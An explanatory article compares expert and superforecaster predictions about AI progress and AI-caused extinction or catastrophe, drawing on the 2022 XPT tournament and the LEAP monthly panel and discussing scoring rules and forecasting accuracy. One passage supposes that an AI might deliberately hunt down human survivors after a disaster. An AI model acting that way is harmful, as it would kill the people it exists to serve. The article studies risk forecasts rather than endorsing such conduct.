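# How experts and superforecasters disagree about the future of AI

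## The forecasters and how their forecasts are scored

Since 2022, researchers have asked panels of domain experts and superforecasters how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and whether it could cause a catastrophe. The domain experts do AI research, build AI systems in industry, or study AI policy and economics. The superforecasters have predicted events, mostly in world politics, more accurately than nearly everyone else who tried, but they may have no special knowledge of AI.

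*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament (XPT) in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Nobody can check either forecast for decades, so anyone choosing between them has to judge how credible each group is.

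### What the panels ask for

A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely an event is to happen by a given date. Some thinkers, including John Stuart Mill, doubted that anyone can attach a probability to a unique event. Others answer that every event is unique in some respect (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*), and that any probability estimate depends on which past cases one compares the event with. In practice, a researcher can collect a few hundred forecasts from one person and compare them with what happened.

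Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, though studies set the exact threshold differently. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, even one that causes few deaths.

Panels usually report a median, the middle answer. Suppose five people put the risk of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 40%. The median is 0.5%, but the mean is 8.4%, almost all of it from the person who answered 40%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly survey that has compared experts and superforecasters since 2025, reports medians for most questions and means where each person's probabilities must add up to 100%.

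Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, took lists of countries and groups that might plausibly acquire nuclear weapons and counted how many went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. They found five in 42 cases, or 12% over 25 years. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the lists would have lowered the rate without providing any information about Pakistan, so the base rate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, or reference class. Reasoning from a reference class is called the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case, such as who runs the weapons programme and how much enriched uranium they have, is called the inside view. Human extinction has never happened, so a forecaster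 estimating the risk from AI must either pick a looser reference class, such as past technologies, or argue from the details of AI itself.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. One question in a US government tournament asked whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not. Conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements that a single overall probability would not show. One person might put 50% on very capable AI arriving by some date and 2% on extinction if it does, while another might say 5% and 20%. If neither sees any danger from weaker AI, both put the overall risk of extinction from AI at 1%, even though they disagree about how likely very capable AI is to arrive by that date and how dangerous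 it would be.

### Scoring a forecast

Write the forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (f − x)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(f) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not

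Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and zero is perfect. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score is 0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20. Someone who says 50% every day gets 0.25 and 0.69 whatever the weather. Many papers use an older version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

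Both rules reward honesty. If the true chance of rain is p, a forecast of f earns on average a Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

as Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out. The first term is the unpredictability of the weather, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears only when f equals p. A prize for first place alone would spoil the incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that people lying second or third near the end of a contest then do better to abandon their real probabilities and gamble on extreme ones.

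The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but log scores of 4.6 and 6.9. If a very unlikely event does not happen, both scores barely separate one low forecast from another. For example, if humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast of extinction will receive a Brier score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001. That difference is about a hundredth of the Brier score for a 70% forecast of rain on a day when it rains, which is 0.09.

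### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts in the 1980s. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that Tetlock had noticed highly credentialed analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism until 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Long Now (2007) puts the number of predictions at 28,000, while a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, puts it at 82,361. The experts typically spread their probabilities over three outcomes per question, so the larger figure probably counts each probability separately.

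In a typical question, as Collins summarizes it in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts predicted whether a country's growth would fall below 1.75%, land between 1.75% and 3.25%, or exceed 3.25%. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three. They did no better inside their own specialism than outside it. About 15% of the events they called nearly impossible happened, and about 27% of those they called certain did not. They far outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, but did worse than a simple rule that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than statistical models. Accuracy was associated with style of thought. "Foxes", who drew on many small ideas and changed their minds, outscored "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

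Tetlock and colleagues deny that the study showed experts do no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, as is popularly claimed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), objected that the study left out questions the experts would have thought too easy to ask, and so tested them only where their field had no settled answer. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about expertise in general, but it is less reassuring about expert forecasts of AI risk, because that is the kind of contested question the study included. It also doesn't explain why experts did worse than simple extrapolation on the same questions.

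### The IARPA tournament and the top 2%

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a competition among five university teams to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year, using over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. The project trained people in probability and told them to look at several reference classes, or groups of similar cases, before considering what was special about the one they were forecasting.

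The questions covered a wide range of topics, including pandemics, changes of leader, negotiations and economic shifts. One asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within about two months. The horizons were short. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 199 questions from the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days. IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

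After the first year, the project selected its top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year, they were much more accurate than the other forecasters. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, their forecasts from a question's first week averaged 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the averages were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26.

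The term "superforecaster" has since broadened slightly. Murphy and colleagues apply it to anyone who finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament, or whom the company Good Judgment later selected for high accuracy on its public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament.

### Luck or skill

Every contest has a top 2%, even one decided by luck. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points would beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. When he simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants submit nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, while a few of the many middling ones happen to err in the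 direction that events then take. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, the better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than one would guess. The model assumes that contestants err independently, which Aldous acknowledges is unrealistic because real forecasters read the same news.

Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance on forecasters' scores. If two people's probabilities differ by 0.1 on every question, chance alone will typically move the gap between their average Brier scores by up to 0.01 over 100 questions, so MacKay wants to see a gap above 0.02 before crediting either with more skill. But if one of them knew the true probabilities exactly, the expected gap would be only 0.01, and by the same standard it could take about 400 questions to tell the two apart. Forecasters also have to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable.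 A forecaster in a desert will get better scores for predicting rain than an equally good one in a wet city, and MacKay sees no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

The IARPA project chose its first 60 superforecasters based on 85 questions, so some of them had surely been lucky. A group picked for luck would have slid back towards the average on the next 114 questions, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports the same for two years in a row. By Kokotajlo's account, about 70% of individual superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next, and across all forecasters one year's accuracy correlated with the next year's at 0.65.

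The 60 now worked with one another, which might explain part of this. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, offer a partial check because they left out the elite teams. They followed 743 other forecasters and picked the best and worst 100 after the first 25 questions had closed. The two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. Some of the 743 had training or teammates that others lacked, so talent may not explain the whole gap, but luck cannot explain much of it.

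Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) finds that superforecasters were more accurate than the other users of the company's site at every distance up to 300 days before the outcome. Their error at 300 days was smaller than the other users' error at 30 days. The company is reporting on its own forecasters, but the finding fits the tournament data. There is much less evidence on forecasts more than about a year ahead, and almost none on probabilities below 1%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback and tiny probabilities among the reasons ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting such risks.

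### What makes someone an expert

Domain experts don't have to pass an accuracy test to join a panel. Murphy and colleagues looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy specialists. These experts can tell whether a technical claim is plausible and may anticipate a development before it reaches the news. Turning that knowledge into a well-judged probability is a separate skill that people learn from feedback, which forecasts about 2100 do not provide. Tetlock and colleagues also worry that experts may overstate the dangers of their own subject because they have a career interest in its importance.

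They tested this on forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had gathered in 1988 and 1997. They counted people as experts if they had made the topic a good part of their career or had written on it. Experts were clearly more accurate on the spread of nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 (on the 0-to-1 scale) against 0.057 for non-experts. Both groups overestimated the danger, but the experts did so less, which is the opposite of what the worry about careers would lead us to expect. Expertise made no significant difference on changes to national borders, where experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. The samples were tiny, with only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counting as experts on nuclear proliferation.

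## The 2022 tournament and the size of the split

The 3% and 0.38% forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, applied for funding to run it. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included his personal estimates of how likely various threats were to destroy humanity's prospects. People often cited those estimates because there were no better ones. Karger recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody had yet asked a large group of experts the same carefully defined questions about all the main threats.

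### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. (Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers, but the accompanying table counts answers from 88 superforecasters.) The experts came from several fields, so each risk had few specialists, with about 30 for AI and about ten for nuclear war.

Between June and October 2022, they went through four stages:

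1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. The organisers formed teams of superforecasters and teams of experts, mixing the experts' fields. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other directly, and asked everyone to revise again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

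Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI systems. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and a catastrophe meant that 10% of humanity died within five years. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. The Black Death killed well over 10% of humanity, but over decades.

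Participants could earn money for accuracy on the questions that would resolve soonest. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, an approach Karger and colleagues had argued for before the tournament. The organisers also gave cash prizes for persuasion to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

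### The forecasts for 2100

The table shows the median forecasts. The any-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the two AI rows, "experts" means the 30 or so AI specialists, and in the other two it means experts from every field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
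| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

The ratio between the groups' forecasts is larger for AI extinction than for AI catastrophe, but the difference in percentage points is much smaller, at under three points compared with about ten. Karger thinks both measures are useful. The ratio matters to someone weighing the cost of a safety measure against the damage it might prevent. They multiply the damage by its probability, so an eightfold difference in probability means an eightfold difference in the benefit. The difference in percentage points matters to someone who just wants the chance of an AI catastrophe to be below 5%. They would have a lot to do if the experts are right, but no more to do if the superforecasters are, because the superforecasters' estimate is already below 5%.

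The ratio between the two groups' forecasts was much larger for earlier dates. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, or one in a million, a 200-fold difference. For 2050, the forecasts were 1.1% and 0.03%. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the risk through 2100 in the second half of the century, while the experts placed less than two-thirds of it there.

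The groups also disagreed about nuclear war by a similar ratio. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a difference of about sevenfold but less than half a percentage point. Experts gave an 8% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. Alexander considers both answers reasonable, since history alone would suggest about 20% but medicine has improved. The organisers kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%.

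The two groups gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger takes this as a sign that experts are not gloomier about everything. But there is good data on how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so pessimists and optimists have little room to disagree. The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that part of the dispute is about how fragile the world is in general.

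Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas an AI, as Alexander points out, could deliberately hunt down any survivors. Sceptics in the tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to put so much effort into killing people in remote places.

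Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Answering after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

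### Disagreement inside each group

Some AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's answers. Only five AI experts were in that top fifth, and their median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.24%, so at least three AI experts were below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The 16 superforecasters in their group's top fifth had a median of 0.088%. At the high end, one participant has since reported a forecast of 22%.

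The medians depend on who is included. The superforecasters' median tournament forecast of extinction from AI was 0.38%, but it drops to 0.225% among the 78 who responded to the survey after the tournament. Leaving out about ten people therefore cuts the figure by 40%. The AI experts' median also falls, from 3% to 2%, so the ratio between the groups only changes from about eight to about nine. The gap is fairly robust, but the 0.38% figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

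### What both groups expected from AI

Superforecasters expected powerful AI within four decades, though later than the experts did. The organisers asked when an AI system would first have a long list of advanced capabilities, and the median answers were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts' median for the year by which AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers was 2038, and the superforecasters' was 2050. The groups barely differed on how well AI would do by 2030 on three standard tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and the comprehension of long texts.

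The two groups differed much more about AI's effect on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggests that someone can expect AI to become very capable and still think that growth will never jump, because companies will adopt AI gradually and governments will regulate it.

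In the survey after the tournament, the organisers tested how much the risk forecasts depended on the arrival of powerful AI. For one pair of questions, they told people to assume that by 2070 there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as much as that would. For another pair, they told people to assume "transformative AI", meaning AI in a world where annual output had jumped more than 15% above its previous peak.

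| Median chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3.0 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The gap for 2100 appears slightly narrower when forecasters assume AGI, and much narrower when they look another century ahead. However, as Hadshar quotes the survey, the AGI question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. The answers for 2100, 6% and 1%, match the forecasts that experts in general and superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. If people took the question literally, assuming AGI may not have raised their estimates at all. Either way, a sixfold difference remains between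 people who all assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, so disagreement about when it arrives cannot be the main explanation.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, gives a somewhat different account. In a passage Alexander quotes, he guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Many superforecasters suspected that the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, but became less sure of this after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation.

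These accounts are compatible if the superforecasters expected AI to do well on tests and even match people at many tasks, but doubted that it would far surpass human abilities. The tournament results cannot confirm this because, as Alexander notes, the organisers never asked whether or when AI would greatly surpass human intelligence.

### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups' views would move closer together.

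Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the following year. But when the institute asked a few XPT participants again in May 2023, after the release of the more capable GPT-4, most kept their original forecasts. Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, lowered it only to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

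One reason for the deadlock may be that the two sides made similar short-run forecasts. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median answers to the short-run questions were much the same. The argument about 2100 was therefore unlikely to be settled by the first 38 questions to resolve, which the Forecasting Research Institute covers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

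### Complaints about the debate

Several participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions instead of focusing on a few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The organisers had asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more.

Others described their experience in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. This person's dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on a complex subject and would have preferred calls. Many participants were tired by the time the experts and superforecasters met in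 the third stage. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger accepts part of this criticism and calls it a flaw that there were too many short-run questions for the organisers to measure whether people converged on them. But Karger doubts that better engagement would have produced agreement about AI risk. For a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments, yet they hardly converged. This is good evidence that lack of time was not the only obstacle in 2022. It does not show that the 2022 debates were good, and some answers were careless. One participant remembers people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

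### Doubts about the participants

McCluskey also questioned the participants' expertise, having met nobody in the tournament with substantial knowledge of machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, but a sceptical participant similarly complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. To choose the experts, two analysts had independently sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Karger says that the experts included people working in industry with a strong record on the central research topics. Even so, a publication record can qualify someone who has never worked on the most advanced systems, and even a few weak choices matter in a panel of 30.

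The experts may also have already been unusually worried about AI before the tournament. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause extinction. A commenter on the institute's announcement added that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is an odder choice for a busy academic than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who agreed to it may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

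Karger points out that selection could also have worked the other way. The most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, which would have left those who remained more worried than the average superforecaster. Karger is not very concerned about selection among the experts, because their forecasts resembled those in earlier expert surveys. This is only partly reassuring, since those surveys also depended on who chose to reply.

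A last criticism is that asking for percentages may have inflated the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody tested this on the participants. If percentages did inflate their answers, they could have done so for both groups, which would make both medians too high but wouldn't explain why one was eight times the other.

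## The monthly panel that has compared the groups since 2025

The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts predate most of what people now know about AI. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, began asking a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions about AI roughly once a month. It plans to do so for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can repeat a question and see who has changed their mind.

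### Who answers and how

LEAP began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, though not all of them answer every survey. For the second survey, in August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. More than half were economists or policy researchers, who may follow AI closely without building it. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

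Each survey, or wave, has a theme. The tenth, in June and July 2026, was about possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its results. Murphy and colleagues report that experts typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote an average of 92 words to explain a forecast. Superforecasters wrote more, with about 47% of their explanations running past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

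When the answer is a quantity, panelists give a middle estimate, a low one that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. For example, the median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The experts' median low estimate was 9%, still about double the late 2024 level.

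Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with either 10% or 20% of work hours, with equal probability, and another thinks it will be either 20% or 30%. Each expert's two values lie five points from that expert's average (15% or 25%), and the two averages lie five points from the joint average of 20%, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute equally to the total variation. Across all the panel's questions that asked for a range, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

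Experts sometimes disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Their professions explain little of this disagreement, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers as groups. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed in the first three waves. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress, as they did in the fourth wave, on AI research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

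### Three scenarios for 2030

Several of LEAP's questions depend on three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review the research on almost any topic as well as a good PhD student, but it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. It can do about half the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human help.

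In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it widely. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the time.

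The survey asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. When the institute published its first results in November 2025, it mistakenly reported the average answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the mistake, and another user, the blogger titotal, investigated it. titotal explains that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will be elected.

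The following example is adapted from one of titotal's. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it does happen, the expert expects 90% of panelists to recognise it and choose "rapid". If it does not, the expert expects 20% of them to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores this question by squared error, so the best forecast is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probability. An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should therefore answer 36%. If the institute scored by the plain distance between forecast and result, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

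Working back from an answer to a belief is just as hard. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. Another expert who gave the same answer, but expected 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, would think it about 33% likely.

Many panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to giving the probability of rapid progress instead. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

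The institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about panelists' votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still count the votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the panel's collective verdict is more useful than the opinion of one stubborn member, and that an error in one of 18 questions had no large effect on the paper's main findings. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but the question was also the closest the survey came to asking whether AI would transform the world within five years. titotal suggests asking people directly for their probabilities, then adding questions that the institute can score. Two other questions asked about a percentage of the panel, though titotal found them less confusing.

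Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. With no slower option, panelists may have treated the slow scenario as the minimum. One of the paper's authors replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario.

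### AGI and the size of AI's impact

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. This time it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

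Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. Combining the experts' median answers therefore gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). Again assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, or 20% overall, and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. On these figures, the overall chance would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

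The AGI question also relies on the panel's judgement, because AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. But forecasters estimate the probability that such a majority will form, which avoids confusing a probability with a share of votes. They only have to allow for the chance that the majority is wrong.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress on software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes a human expert and how often AI completes it. The median superforecaster thought that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the first LEAP surveys, the experts had usually expected more progress.

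The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch"). The table shows the average expected level among panelists who answered both times.

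| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. They may have changed more because they had more to correct. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts had.

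Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The share of experts choosing "century" also rose, from 38% to 53%. Forecasts for the top of the scale changed much less. The average expert put 32% on level 9 or above in the first survey and 35% in the repeat.

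By 2026, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities to the top of the scale. Experts put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, and superforecasters put 23% and 8.5%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about AI's effects. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. More than two-thirds of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half of superforecasters.

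### Harm and catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

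The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the same 10% threshold as the XPT. Panelists gave one forecast assuming slow progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' forecasts with no assumption about progress.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | No assumption | Rapid progress by 2030 |
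|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The wording error does not affect these figures, since people were told which scenario to assume. But it does mean the 23% figure can't be used as a probability for combining the columns.

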